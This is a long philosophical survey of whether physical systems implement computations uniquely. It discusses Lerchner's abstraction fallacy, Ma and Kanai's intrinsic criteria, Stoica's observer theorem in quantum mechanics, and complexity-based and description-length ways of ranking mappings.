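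He claims to prove more generally that, under broad conditions, a computer working out the result for one input is also working out the results for all possible inputs. As an illustration, he wrote a program that computes one result and then decodes it into all the others. He says that if such a machine had thoughts, it would have many at once, possibly opposite ones, in minds unaware of one another. He also offers a probabilistic argument that human minds do not have this ambiguity, and concludes that thinking is not computation.

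The decoding program is weaker evidence than the counter. A decoder that turns one result into another may be doing the second computation itself, just as the mapping computed the parity when a tape of stored bits seemed to do so. The counter is ambiguous because it is symmetrical. Each of its states leads to the next in the same loop, so only their names distinguish 2 from 3. A computationalist can accept this and say that brain states differ in more than their names, because each has a different place in a very irregular structure.

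Stoica also assumes that a system can carry out a computation without having the computation's internal structure. Computer scientists need this assumption, because otherwise a small universal machine, such as the one with 18 internal states and two symbols, could not simulate all other machines. But Chalmers can reject the assumption for minds, since he requires the system's parts to match the computation's parts.

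Another of Stoica's examples shows how a mapping can exist without an interpreter using it. With fully homomorphic encryption, a server processes data without decrypting it, and nobody could tell what the data were by examining its circuits. Suppose the server encrypts every bit separately and stores it in its own place, and everyone then loses the key. On Chalmers's definition, the server can still carry out the original computation, because a suitable mapping exists even if nobody knows it.

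### Lerchner's mapmaker

Lerchner uses the dependence on interpretation to argue that computation can't produce experience. He starts by asking where the abstract states and the mapping in the standard definition of implementation exist. His argument has four steps:

1. Abstract states are concepts. A creature forms the concept of red by extracting what its many experiences of red have in common, so concepts exist only in beings that already have experiences.
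2. Physics does not supply symbols. A transistor may settle at 5 volts, but it takes a further step, which he calls alphabetisation, to treat a whole range of voltages as the single symbol "1". A change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event that the alphabet ignores.
3. Only an experiencing agent can take that step. He calls this agent the mapmaker, because "observer" sounds too passive.
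4. Computation therefore depends on experience and cannot be what produces it. Physics gives rise to consciousness, consciousness to concepts, and concepts to computation.

Reversing this order is what he calls the abstraction fallacy. He does not claim that only living things can be conscious.

His main example is a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. One key for interpreting the voltages turns the series into a melody, another into the same melody backwards, and a third into stock market prices. A fourth divides the voltages differently and produces noise. Nothing about the voltages makes any one key more correct than the others.

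The first three keys change only what the voltages stand for, and a computational functionalist can say that it doesn't matter whether a state stands for a note or a price. The device also goes through only one series of voltages, so the example shows at most that a trace is ambiguous. The fourth key is more troubling because it changes which voltages count as the same, as the two groupings of Shagrir's gate do.

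### Lerchner and his critics

Lerchner anticipates several objections. One is that the mapmaker sounds like a little person who sits inside the brain and reads its symbols. He answers that the mapmaker is the whole organism, whose metabolism filters its continuous surroundings into discrete states without any deliberate choice. Another objection is that consciousness might emerge from a complicated computation the way wetness emerges from water molecules. He replies that wetness depends on what the molecules physically do, whereas a computation is a description, and making a description more complicated does not turn it into a physical process.

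He also denies that neural networks or robots escape the argument. A neural network on a digital chip calculates with numbers from a finite list. On an analogue chip, a charge becomes a "readout" only when someone identifies it as one. A robot's sensors turn continuous voltages into numbers on a scale engineers chose, so its program still handles only symbols.

*Computation Enables Action* replies that the mapmaker is part of the brain, so its work might also be computation. It also quotes Alex Bogdan's complaint that Lerchner's view of concepts "risks deciding the issue by definition". The complaint seems right, because Chalmers defines an abstract state as just a position in a structure, such as the state that follows B, and an object can occupy that position without anyone having a concept of it. Describing something does require a describer, but the fact that biologists had to sort animals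 into species doesn't imply that biologists could not have evolved from earlier species.

Lerchner's answer to the homunculus objection creates another problem for him. If an organism's metabolism can sort its surroundings into discrete states without an interpreter, he would have to explain why the physics of a transistor cannot do the same. Replying that the organism has experiences and the transistor doesn't would assume what his argument was supposed to show.

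His argument from causes has a similar problem. He says that a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because anything hurts, but the same is true of a neuron when it fires. He believes that pain can still have effects in a brain because it is part of the brain's physical make-up. A computationalist can likewise say that a computation has effects because it is a pattern in a machine's physical make-up.

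Lerchner also rejects the fading qualia argument. He holds that experience requires metabolism, so he sees no mystery in Joe losing experience when chips that copy only the electrical behaviour of neurons replace them. But Chalmers asked what Joe would be like halfway through the replacement, and this answer doesn't address that.

Other critics of computationalism defend a claim that relies less on concepts. In *From Maps to Metabolism* (November 2026), Bishop and Nasuto traced much of Lerchner's argument to earlier writers, including Searle and Alfred Korzybski, who wrote that the map is not the territory. They accept that recent theories of computation, which tie it to physical mechanisms, are an advance. But they maintain that someone must still choose the system's boundary, its states and the mapping, and that the physical facts do not determine these choices. This claim is close to premise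 2, and it would remain a serious objection even if abstract states were not concepts.

### Piccinini's mechanisms

Piccinini's theory is the best known of these. He defines a computing system as a mechanism whose function is to manipulate certain physical states according to a rule. The rule depends only on differences between the states, so the same computation could use voltages or water pressures. Engineers may call the states 0 and 1 or anything else, but which voltages belong to the same digit depends on how the mechanism treats them. If the next component responds in the same way to every voltage below 5 volts, all those voltages are one digit.

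This is a good answer to the second step of Lerchner's argument. The change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts makes no difference to the computation because it makes no difference to the next component, and no mapmaker has to decide to ignore it. Lerchner objects that grouping a mechanism's stable states into an alphabet still requires an outsider, but the melody example he uses to support this mostly shows that the choice of names for the states is arbitrary.

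The three-range gate is a better test. Its output depends on whether its inputs are low or middle, so by itself the gate has three digits. If the next component treats low and middle alike, there are only two digits, and the gate computes AND. Piccinini's account gives a definite result in each case, but only after we decide how much of the gate's surroundings to include.

### Ma and Kanai's two criteria

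In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (June 2026), Ma and Kanai reply to Lerchner and similar critics. Piccinini's account is one precedent for their reply. They agree that a voltage needs an observer to mean "1", but once a circuit exists, the voltage can open a gate or change what the circuit does next without an observer. They argue that if consciousness is computational, which they don't try to show, it must depend on an organisation that the system has by itself. They give two conditions that any such organisation must meet.

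The first condition, C1, is that the property must not depend on labels. To test this, we rename the system's variables and states without changing how it behaves, and see whether the property remains. The way a heart moves blood passes this test, but which side of a coin counts as heads does not, because that is a convention. Ma and Kanai compare properties that pass with the angles of a triangle, which stay the same when we swap, rotate or reflect the coordinate axes.

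C1 gives sensible results for the four-state counter. "The counter is at 2" fails because it depends on what the states are named, while "the counter has four states in a loop" passes because it is true whatever they are named.

The second condition, C2, has two parts. The system must have several variables that affect one another, and it must respond in a characteristic way when someone intervenes and changes one of them. Ma and Kanai use simple devices to show that each part excludes something:

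- A strip made of two metals bends as it warms up. It responds reliably when someone changes its temperature, but it has only one relevant variable, so nothing in it affects anything else.
- A recording can replay everything a complicated system did. If someone changes a state halfway through, the playback does not react as the original system would have.

A Hopfield network meets both conditions, C1 and C2. It consists of connected nodes that settle into one of several stored patterns. It returns to the same pattern after a small disturbance and moves to another after a larger one. Renaming the nodes and their connections does not change the patterns. Ma and Kanai do not think the network is conscious, because C1 and C2 are necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. They add that a standard chatbot fails C2 across sessions because its internal activity stops between them.

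C2 contains a version of the counterfactual condition, so Bishop's stripped robots and Maudlin's water troughs are problems for it too. Whether a system meets C2 could depend on a jammed part that never moves.

### Labels, partitions and grain

Ma and Kanai think their opponents confuse three kinds of choice, which they call tiers.

- Labels: someone names a voltage "1", or calls a series of voltages a melody. The choice is arbitrary, and no experience can depend on it.
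- Partitions: a researcher decides where the system ends, which variables describe it and which interventions to consider. These choices depend on a theory, but experiments can show that they are mistaken.
- Grain: once the partition is in place, someone has to choose how finely to describe the system's states. Ma and Kanai hold that the system's own behaviour can settle this.

The paper's main argument against Lerchner is that a partition of a system's states, unlike a label, can be wrong about the system. Suppose we call positions 0 to 4 of the brass wheel "low" and positions 5 to 9 "high". If the crank turns the wheel one notch from position 3, the wheel stays low, but if it starts from position 4, the wheel becomes high. So this partition gives no definite rule for what happens when a low wheel moves one notch. The partition into even and odd does, because each notch changes even to odd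 or odd to even. Nobody's preferences affect which partitions give a definite rule, so it is wrong to say that every way of dividing up a system is as good as any other.

Ma and Kanai suggest selecting a grain using a measure of the system's behaviour. One candidate is effective information, which Erik Hoel developed. An experimenter puts the system into each of its possible states equally often and measures how much the result reveals about the preceding state. For a noiseless gate, this is the uncertainty of the output, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each output.

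If we keep the three ranges separate, the original gate has nine pairs of inputs. One pair gives a low output, one gives a high output and seven give a middle output, which makes 0.99 bits of effective information. The AND reading has four pairs, of which one gives 1 and three give 0, which makes 0.81 bits. The OR reading also has 0.81 bits. The three-valued description therefore has the most effective information, and we can calculate this without knowing what anybody uses the gate for.

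But the numbers depend on the interventions. Suppose the experimenter picks voltages at random from 0 to 10, so that a high voltage is twice as likely as a middle one. The three-valued description still scores highest, at 1.12 bits, but AND and OR no longer tie, scoring 0.81 and 0.34 bits respectively. Different measures can also select different grains. Integrated information theory, for example, selects the grain at which a system's effects on itself are greatest. Ma and Kanai acknowledge this, and say that the choice of measure depends on what one takes consciousness to be.

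Ma and Kanai find a similar difficulty when they apply their criteria to the "Beautiful Loop", a theory that explains consciousness through a system's beliefs about the world and about itself. In a computer built to fit the theory, the voltages would change in the same way no matter what anyone called them. But the theory is about beliefs, and Ma and Kanai consider it an open question whether the variables that represent beliefs belong to the system or only to the scientist's model of it.

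### Can an experiment choose the variables?

Ma and Kanai acknowledge that their result is conditional. A system's behaviour determines the grain only after someone has fixed a boundary, a partition and a set of interventions, and they offer no principle by which the system itself would fix these. They rely on experiments instead. A neuroscientist can describe a brain in terms of single neurons or groups of neurons, and membrane voltages or firing rates. These descriptions usually keep different information, so they can lead to different predictions, and an experiment can favour one of them.

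Equivalent descriptions always make the same predictions. In the swap that is also a controlled-NOT, one description uses bits *a* and *b*, and the other uses *a* and *s*, where *s* is 1 if the bits differ. Suppose both bits are 0 and an experimenter changes *a* to 1. This changes one variable in the first description but two in the second, because *s* also becomes 1. Both descriptions correctly predict that after the next step *a* will be 0 and *b* will be 1.

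Suppose the experimenter changes both bits to 1 instead. This is two changes in the first description but only one in the second, since *s* is still 0. Both descriptions correctly predict that nothing will change at the next step, and both also predict correctly from every other state the experimenter could choose. They differ only in which actions count as changing a single variable, so no experiment can show that either is wrong.

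Ma and Kanai also say that a partition is bad if it hides stable relations that another captures. The second description makes it obvious that *s* never changes, but this follows easily from the first, so neither description hides anything.

C2 still gives different results for the swap and the controlled-NOT, because only the swap's variables depend on each other in the way C2 requires.

Whether C1 can help depends on what counts as a relabelling. If changing from *a* and *b* to *s* and *a* counts, then C1 excludes every property that holds in only one of the descriptions, including the mutual dependence that C2 requires. If it does not count, C1 excludes properties that depend on how the variables are named but not those that depend on which variables are chosen, so we need another way to choose the right variables.

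The comparison with a triangle makes this worse, because rotating the axes mixes the coordinates rather than just renaming them. The two masses on springs have positions *x*₁ and *x*₂, with sum *u* and difference *v*. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns *x*₁ and *x*₂ into *u* and *v*, apart from scale and a minus sign. If such a rotation is harmless under C1, it can't be an intrinsic fact that the system has two parts that affect each other, because *u* and *v* never affect each other.

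In practice, experiments seem to favour the masses. A finger can easily push one mass, while changing *u* without changing *v* requires pushing both masses equally, but someone could build a tool to do that. Which variable is easier to change therefore depends on the tool, and the tool also has many equivalent descriptions, so Hemmo and Shenker's regress may begin again.

A defender can answer that forces in general, not just those involving fingers, act between things that are close together. Work by Cotler and colleagues suggests that this locality may rule out nearly all the other ways of dividing a system. This seems to be the best reply, but it relies on the laws of physics rather than on experiments with brains, and Ma and Kanai would have to add locality to their criteria. The reply would also fail if the laws allowed several equally local divisions that implied different sets of observers.

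## Symmetries of physical law and the observers they allow

Stoica argues that the laws do allow this. His alternative descriptions keep the parts and the laws the same but change what the parts are doing, whereas the earlier descriptions of counters and qubits changed which parts affect which. In *Are observers reducible to structures?*, Stoica (2024) concludes that if the right structure were enough to make something a conscious observer, observers would know nothing about the world around them.

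### States as clock hands

Quantum mechanics represents the complete state of a system by a state vector, an arrow of length 1 in an abstract space with many dimensions. By itself, one such arrow is just like another. To get information from it, we need a basis, a set of perpendicular directions along which we can measure its components. In the position basis, each direction stands for one arrangement of the particles.

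An observable is a measurable quantity, such as a particle's position. Mathematically, it is an operator that picks out certain directions and attaches a number to each. If the state vector points in one of these directions, the quantity's value is that direction's number. The Hamiltonian, which determines how the state changes, is the observable for energy.

In the Hamiltonian's own basis, each component of the state keeps a fixed length and rotates at a constant speed set by its energy. The square of its length is the probability of finding that energy. Everything that happens in the world consists of changes in the angles between these components.

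A unitary transformation turns the whole space of states without stretching it. It commutes with the Hamiltonian if transforming the state and then waiting gives the same result as waiting and then transforming it. When all the energy levels are different, only transformations that rotate the phase of each energy component by its own fixed angle do this.

Let *S* be a transformation of this kind. Applying *S* to the position and momentum observables gives new observables with the same possible values. Stoica considers particles whose Hamiltonian is their kinetic energy plus a potential energy that depends on the distance between each pair. In the new variables the Hamiltonian has the same formula, with new "distances" in place of the old ones. The new variables therefore obey the same laws, which are just as local as before. But the state vector usually has different components in the new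 basis, so the matter seems to be arranged differently.

### Last week's world in today's state

The simplest choice of *S* is the passage of time. It commutes with the Hamiltonian because waiting a week and then a day is the same as waiting a day and then a week. A particle's new position is then the position it had a week ago, calculated from the present state of the world.

A weight on a spring is a simple classical case. In suitable units, its position *x* changes at the rate *p*, and its momentum *p* changes at the rate −*x*. Let *X* = −*p* and *P* = *x*. Then *X* changes at the rate *P*, and *P* at the rate −*X*, so the new variables follow the same law. They are the position and momentum that the weight had a quarter of a cycle earlier. When the weight passes through the centre with *p* = 1, the new variables describe a weight at rest at *X* = −1.

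In the same way, today's state of the whole world looks exactly like last week's, people included, when described in the right variables. Longer shifts also work, and Stoica mentions the times of Genghis Khan and the dinosaurs. Suppose someone's headache ended last Tuesday. In the shifted variables, today's state contains that person's aching brain, with the same parts, laws and dispositions to react. If every such description counts, the equivalence criterion implies that the headache is happening today.

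Neither the ordinary nor the shifted variables are more basic under the laws. Someone who started with the shifted variables would have to calculate the ordinary positions by running the laws forward a week. This is a reply to the objection that the calculation does all the computing here, as the mapping did when a tape of stored bits seemed to compute parity.

Stoica's theorem is meant to rule out a possible defense of the criterion, which accepts the extra headache on the grounds that it happened anyway and only its date is in doubt.

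### The theorem about observers

Suppose an observer remembers that there is a red apple in the kitchen, and there is. Stoica's argument has three steps.

1. In another possible state of the world, the observer is exactly the same but the apple is green. Some unitary transformation connects the two states. So there are variables in which the actual state looks like the one with the green apple.
2. The transformation can be one that commutes with the Hamiltonian, so the laws are the same in both sets of variables. For this step Stoica relies on a lemma about quantum measurements from Stoica (2023), *The prince and the pauper*.
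3. All the alternative surroundings are equally common. So if we consider every set of variables in which this observer appears, the observer's memory of the apple is right no more often than a random guess.

If structure were enough for consciousness, all these observer-like structures would be conscious, and their memories would contain no information about the world. Our memories do match the world, so Stoica concludes that structure isn't enough. In his view, only one set of variables contains conscious observers, not counting sets that differ from it by harmless changes such as moving the origin of the coordinates. The observer-like structures in other variables are zombies, which match us in structure but feel nothing. He applies this argument to computationalism and functionalism, and also to the identity theory if it reduces the brain to its physical structure.

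It makes no difference if we replace the observer by the whole room the observer is in, because the kitchen can still vary.

A toy world can illustrate the steps. It contains an apple, which never changes colour, and an observer whose memory is blank, "red", "green" or confused. The memory changes once a minute.

| Apple | A blank memory | A wrong memory |
|---|---|---|
| Red | alternates with "red" | "green" alternates with confused |
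| Green | alternates with "green" | "red" alternates with confused |

An observer who starts with a blank memory is never wrong. The eight states form four pairs, and a transformation preserves the law if it maps every pair to a pair. There are 2⁴ × 4! = 384 such transformations, and each gives a set of variables. Suppose the apple is red and the memory is "red". The memory is still "red" in 96 of the 384 sets, but it is right in only half of those, because the apple is red in 48 and green in the other 48.

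### Which worlds can appear?

This result depends on the details of the law. Suppose we remove the confused state, so that a wrong memory never changes. The six remaining states consist of two pairs and two states that never change. No transformation that preserves the law can map a paired state to an unchanging one. A red apple remembered as red can now look like a green apple remembered as green, but never like a green apple remembered as red. For a paired state, the memory is either blank or right in every set of variables.

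In quantum mechanics, the probabilities of the different energies impose a similar restriction. A transformation that commutes with the Hamiltonian can change the phase of each energy component of a state, but not its magnitude. *On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory* (Soulas, Franzmann and Di Biagio, 2025) shows that for a finite system, such a transformation can carry one state to another exactly when both have the same energy probabilities. Stoica therefore claims too much in his third step when he writes that the transformations can reach every state of the surroundings.

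The restriction can be severe. Suppose the observer has 10 basis states, the surroundings have 100, and the 1,000 energy levels of the whole are all different. A new state of the surroundings must then match 999 independent probabilities, but it has only 198 adjustable parameters. If the observer and the surroundings interact, an exact match would be a coincidence.

Stoica can loosen the restriction in two ways. A brain can have the same memories in many different exact states, so the observer need not be identical down to the last particle. The count also assumes a finite number of energy levels, whereas Stoica argues that any world containing an ideal clock, or a particle that travels in a straight line forever, has a Hamiltonian of one simple form whose energies run continuously from minus infinity to infinity. His second step may well hold in such a world, but that doesn't establish it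 for every world with observers.

### Holding the observer still

Stoica also suggests that there are many ways to change the variables for everything outside the observer without changing the observer's own positions and momenta. That seems wrong if the observer interacts with its surroundings.

Suppose the first of the two masses on springs is the observer and the second is the rest of the world. Rearranging the first mass's equation of motion gives *x*₂ = *x*₁″ + 2*x*₁, so new variables that leave *x*₁ and the law unchanged must also leave *x*₂ unchanged. The same reasoning applies to a brain whose particles are subject to the gravity of everything around them. If the particles' positions and the laws stay the same, so must the forces on the particles, and those forces depend on where the surrounding objects are.

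The proof of the theorem requires only that the observer's state be the same at one moment. In the toy world, a transformation can carry "red apple, memory 'red'" to "green apple, memory 'red'" and also carry a blank memory to a confused one. The two observers match now but differ a minute later. Stoica accepts this, and thinks an observer who was only a structure should expect the world to stop making sense at any moment.

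A functionalist could reply that an experience takes time, so a match at a single moment isn't enough. This requirement excludes structures that fall apart immediately, but not an observer who sits in an unchanged room for an hour and has false beliefs only about the kitchen.

### Comparing memories with the right apple

Another objection is that the observer and the world should change together. If we transform both the variables and the state vector, every component stays the same, and the observer is right about the apple again. Stoica answers a similar objection by pointing out that the world has only one state vector. We are asking how that vector looks in different variables, so we cannot change it to suit each set. I think he is right, because transforming both only redescribes the original situation.

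Stoica also argues that the observer in the new variables isn't remembering the colour of our apple. The observable that represents that colour in our variables still has the value "red", whatever other variables someone uses, but in the new variables it represents some other, probably very complicated, property. The new observer would walk into the new kitchen and find the new apple.

But this reply also shows that the time-shift example does not support the theorem. Last week's observer appears in last week's kitchen and remembers it correctly. So shifting the time produces many observers without making any of them ignorant. To get false memories, Stoica needs transformations that rearrange the world in other ways.

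### How often would memories be wrong?

Stoica's phrase "no better than random guess" depends on a way of counting descriptions. He weights them all equally because any other choice would favour some variables over others. But his state space has infinitely many dimensions, and no uniform probability distribution exists over the directions in such a space.

In a finite world the uniform choice makes sense. Suppose no whole-number relation holds among the speeds of the clock hands. The hands then eventually come as close as we like to every combination of angles, and they spend equal time near each. A description chosen uniformly at random therefore looks like the world at a random moment in an endless history. Matter is in equilibrium at nearly all such moments, and most of the brains that do occur are Boltzmann brains, which form by chance, have false memories and soon fall apart.

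The usual answer to Boltzmann brains is that the universe began in an exceptionally orderly state. Roger Penrose estimated that only one state in 10 to the power 10¹²³ is that orderly. Stoica replies that this state looks disorderly in most other variables, so the deluded structures still exist in those variables. Similarly, he argues that natural selection may destroy creatures with false beliefs in our variables but leaves infinitely many deluded structures in others.

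His argument also needs the assumption that we are typical, because even if most observer-like structures are wrong, some are right, and we could be among them. Checking the kitchen doesn't settle the matter, since a deluded observer might remember having checked. A more cautious version of the argument is that if a theory implies that most structures with our memories are deluded, then under that theory we have little reason to trust the observations that led us to it.

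This is still a problem for anyone who counts structures in all variables equally, but less of one for someone who counts only structures in ordinary positions and momenta. Stoica objects that anything calculated from positions and momenta is as real as they are, just as five apples exist wherever there are two apples and three more. Even if that is true, it doesn't follow that patterns in the calculated quantities are conscious. His own solution also singles out one set of variables, based on the intrinsic nature of matter.

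### Classical observers

Stoica extends the theorem to classical physics, where a state is a point that gives every position and momentum. Bernard Koopman and John von Neumann showed how to write classical mechanics using state vectors. Canonical transformations then become unitary transformations that map points to points, and Stoica holds that the same proof applies.

The extension matters because neurons and computers behave almost classically, and without it a computationalist might treat the problem as one for quantum physics alone. But the restriction on which worlds can appear also applies to classical systems. A classical transformation that preserves the Hamiltonian must map each state to one with the same energy, and a state that repeats every hour to another that does. If the new variables must also depend smoothly on the old ones, a chaotic system may allow little more than shifts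 in time, which leave memories accurate.

### Can a Hamiltonian and a state be enough?

Many of Stoica's papers argue against Hilbert-space fundamentalism, a programme that would remove all preferred variables from physics. Its proponents Sean Carroll and Ashmeet Singh hold that the most basic description of the world consists of a list of possible energies and the components of one state vector in an abstract space called Hilbert space. Everything else, including physical space and the fields in it, has to emerge from these.

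This programme is attractive because it would explain which observables are positions and how the world divides into subsystems, both of which standard quantum mechanics stipulates. It also suits theories of quantum gravity in which space is not fundamental. Physicists might also be able to use it to work out where to draw the line between a system and its environment, which they need to know to explain why large objects look classical.

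In *No change in Hilbert space fundamentalism*, Stoica (2026) argues that the programme can't account for change. If two descriptions that differ only by a unitary transformation depict the same reality, then today's Hamiltonian and state depict the same reality as last week's. In the clock analogy, the programme provides no mark from which to measure an angle, so it leaves only the hands' lengths and speeds, which never change.

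A supporter could answer that change is a relation between states at different times. We can measure the angle between today's state vector and last week's, and this angle is the same in every basis. But it depends only on how much time has passed, so it is the same for a week in which someone had a headache as for one in which nobody did.

Stoica allows for a weaker programme, in which we could learn about the laws from the Hamiltonian but not about what is happening. He thinks even that may be too ambitious, because worlds with quite different laws can share a Hamiltonian. His examples include a world with an ideal clock and one with a free massless particle.

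### Locality and the division into subsystems

The programme would have a good start if the Hamiltonian picked out a unique division into subsystems. Its supporters' main evidence for this is a theorem by Cotler, Penington and Ranard about *K*-local Hamiltonians, in which each term involves at most *K* subsystems. As Soulas and colleagues explain, the theorem applies to subsystems of equal size and assumes that at least one Hamiltonian is *K*-local under only one division. If that assumption holds and *K* is small enough, the same is true of almost all *K*-local Hamiltonians. Cotler and colleagues supported the assumption with computer simulations of small systems but did not prove it in general.

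*K*-locality also has little to do with distance. In a row of magnets, a term that links one magnet to another a thousand places away is 2-local because it involves only two subsystems. Newton's gravity is also 2-local, although it acts across the whole universe. Exact *K*-locality is rare, but Soulas and colleagues cite recent work showing that most Hamiltonians are approximately 2-local in some division. If we can expect only approximate locality in nature, the theorem may rule out far fewer divisions than it seems to.

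The theorem counts a whole family of divisions as one. *Does the Hamiltonian determine the tensor product structure and the 3d space?* (Stoica, 2024) shows that this family grows exponentially with the number of subsystems. For ten qubits, the transformations that preserve the Hamiltonian have at least 1,024 adjustable parameters, while those that preserve a given division have only 31. That leaves at least 993 parameters that can be varied to give new divisions with the same Hamiltonian. *Why the Hamilton operator alone is not enough* (2009) had already argued that a physically reasonable division isn't unique even in a two-dimensional case.

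Soulas and colleagues point out that the differences within such a family become relevant once we add a state, although Carroll has described them as irrelevant. Two divisions in the same family can differ in which subsystems are entangled, meaning that the subsystems have no separate state vectors. A physicist who tried to reconstruct space from entanglement would get a different geometry from each division. For the equivalence criterion, the family specifies the parts of a brain and the rules they follow, but not whether the brain is in pain.

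### Adding the state

*3D-Space and the preferred basis cannot uniquely emerge from the quantum structure* (2021), an earlier paper by Stoica, argues that the Hamiltonian and the state, even together, cannot select a division that is both unique and physically relevant. A structure is physically relevant if its relation to the state can differ between states, as the arrangement of matter in space does.

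Soulas and colleagues reply that a structure gets its identity from its relations to other structures. Their method of singling out a division into subsystems works if all the energies are different and none has zero probability. They show that applying the Hamiltonian repeatedly to the state and combining the results can produce every vector in the space. They then specify how entangled each of these vectors is, and at most one division fits the whole list. They admit that this list has less obvious physical meaning than locality, and that they have to choose the number and sizes of the subsystems in advance.

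Stoica points out that if we apply the same list to tomorrow's state, the division changes along with the state, so every subsystem is exactly as entangled as it was today. Experiments show that entanglement does change. We can avoid this conflict by fixing the division at one special moment or by letting the list vary in just the right way, but both amount to choosing the division by hand.

Soulas and colleagues do not discuss Stoica's theorem about observers, and their account of identity doesn't remove his extra observers. Today's state in the shifted variables is equivalent to last week's state in the ordinary variables, not to today's, so the two readings of today's state differ even if only relations count.

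### The quantum factorisation problem

The physicist Max Tegmark asks why conscious observers perceive the division of the world that corresponds to ordinary space, when the mathematics allows many others. He calls this the quantum factorisation problem. He looks for divisions into objects that are strongly integrated inside and fairly independent of one another, as brains and apples are. Independence alone is a poor guide, because he found that nothing ever changes in objects that are as independent as possible.

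Combining the two requirements might work better, and the combination would be based on physics rather than anyone's preferences. It could explain why we don't perceive a world made of quantities like *u* and *v*. But if the test depends only on how the Hamiltonian links the parts, the ordinary variables and those shifted by a week score exactly the same. If it also depends on the state, the shifted variables get the score the ordinary ones had last week, when people were just as conscious as they are today.

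## Ranking the mappings, accepting them all, or denying a fact

Tegmark looked for a physical property that would single out one way of dividing the world. Defenders of computation can instead rank the mappings. Some mappings are short and easy to apply, like the digits painted on the brass wheel, while others seem to contain the computation that someone claims to find in the object. If only the easy mappings count, or if they count much more than the others, rocks may no longer be a problem.

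### What the waterfall contributes

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, defends a version of this idea using complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require. He considers *n* possible initial states of a waterfall. If the laws of physics are reversible, each leads to a different final state. We can number the initial states from 1 to *n* and number the final states so that the waterfall carries out any rearrangement of those numbers. For example, to make it send 1 to 3, we label the final state that follows initial state 1 as "3". With enough states, the rearrangement could represent a chess program. This mapping is correct for all *n* initial states, whereas Putnam's covered only what the rock actually did.

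Suppose someone wants to use the waterfall to choose chess moves. They need one procedure that turns a chess position into an initial state of the water, and another that turns the final state into a good move. For a laptop, both procedures are simple. For the waterfall, it seems overwhelmingly likely that the procedures would have to work out the good move themselves. Aaronson conjectures that for any chess program that consults a waterfall, there is another that plays as well, needs about as much time and memory, and doesn't consult one. If so, the waterfall contributes nothing to the chess, regardless of anyone's preferences.

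Complexity theorists faced a similar difficulty when defining the hardest problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable time, meaning a time that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. A problem counts as one of the hardest if every other such problem can be translated into it. They limit the translator, for example by letting its working memory grow only with the logarithm of the input's length. If the translator could also take a reasonable time, it could solve the original problem by itself, and every problem would qualify. Aaronson concludes that calling two computations equivalent is informative only if the translator is too weak to carry out either of them.

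Suppose the rule limits the mapping to AND, OR and NOT gates in a fixed number of layers, with the number of gates growing at most as a power of the tape's length. Mathematicians proved in the early 1980s that no such circuit can compute parity. The tape that only stores bits therefore fails, because it leaves the parity to the mapping. The running total passes because the mapping can read its switch in one step.

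A mapping can also perform part of the computation. Šekrst and Skansi (2021), in *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?*, describe a child who multiplies 771 by 81. She knows by heart that 7 times 8 is 56, but has to work out the rest. If she had memorised every product of two- and three-digit numbers, she would only have to look up the answer. Šekrst and Skansi say that a huge lookup table feels like cheating because someone has done all the computation beforehand.

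Aaronson's conjecture is unproved, but his reply seems right about waterfalls. The reply is harder to turn into a law about pain. Complexity theory is mostly about how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size, and a particular brain has only one size. Aaronson notes that perfect play on an ordinary chessboard might take about 10⁶⁰ steps, which counts as easy by the formal definition because the number is fixed. He answers that such large constants rarely matter in practice, which is good enough for computer science. The result also depends on how the inputs are written. Factorising a number is trivial if the number is given as a list of its prime factors, so Aaronson has to assume a reasonable encoding, but under premise 3 physics does not determine which encoding to use.

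The test also does little to answer the modest version of the objection. The swap that can also be described as a controlled-NOT passes easily under both descriptions, because computing whether two bits differ takes one gate. Both readings of Shagrir's three-range gate pass easily too.

### Ten bits and a factor of a thousand

Tomasik's essay *How to Interpret a Physical System as a Mind*, on the website Reducing Suffering, replaces the yes-or-no test with a scale. He measures a mapping by the length *K*, in bits, of the shortest program that converts a full record of the physical states into the matching states of the computation. He gives the mapping a weight proportional to 2⁻ᴷ. Ten extra bits cut the weight by a factor of 1,024, and a hundred cut it by a factor of about 10³⁰. An ordinary computer uses the same voltage rule in all its memory cells. A mapping that instead decides separately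 for each of a million cells whether a high voltage means 1 or 0 needs about a million extra bits, so its weight is practically zero.

Preferring short mappings can settle questions that seem ambiguous. Tomasik imagines a machine that learns from rewards written as four binary digits. It repeats an action after the rewards 0011, 0110 and 0111, but stops after 1111, 1011 and 1000. If these are ordinary binary numbers, the machine stopped because its rewards rose from 3, 6 and 7 to 15, 11 and 8. In the usual code for negative numbers, the second set is −1, −5 and −8, so stopping makes sense. The first reading is still possible, but it needs a more complicated explanation of the machine's behaviour.

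But the weights also favour computations that are too simple to matter. Any process implements an automaton that moves from one state to another, if we call everything before noon the first state and everything after noon the second. If the mapping from a brain to a person's mind is 1,000 bits longer than this one, it gets about 10³⁰¹ times less weight, so a rule meant to exclude minds from rocks also nearly excludes them from brains.

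Tomasik sees this problem. He multiplies each computation's moral value by its weight and adds up the results, so he can say that trivial computations have almost no value. He also takes seriously the alternative, that simple processes throughout physics matter more in total than people do. A computationalist could instead take one computation at a time and compare how well different systems implement it. A brain would then score far above a rock for the computation that goes with pain, whatever simpler computations both also implement.

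He also suggests treating the weights as probabilities, as scientists do with theories. A good interpretation would be simple and predict the physical record accurately. But with a long enough record, the best interpretation may just be the laws of physics, with every particle mapped to itself. That describes a brain very well, but it isn't a computation that a brain could share with a silicon copy.

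### Short programs that take a very long time

A program can map a rock to a long computation by reading the time, running the computation for that many steps and reporting the state. This program is only slightly longer than the computation's own program and starting data, even if the run takes billions of steps. So the weights penalise the rock for the length of the program in the mapping, but not for the number of steps it runs. The penalty is huge for a simulated brain but tiny for parity, since "count the 1s" is a very short instruction.

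The encrypted server from Stoica's discussion shows how large the disagreement can be. Suppose the server is simulating a person in pain, and a 256-bit key decrypts its data. A mapping that contains the key is 256 bits longer than a mapping for an unencrypted server, so its weight is about 10⁷⁷ times smaller. But another mapping tries every possible key until one decrypts the data into the states of the simulation. This mapping is only slightly longer than the unencrypted one, although it may need 2²⁵⁶ attempts. Encryption therefore hardly affects the person's pain if only length matters, but almost eliminates it if the mapping must also be fast.

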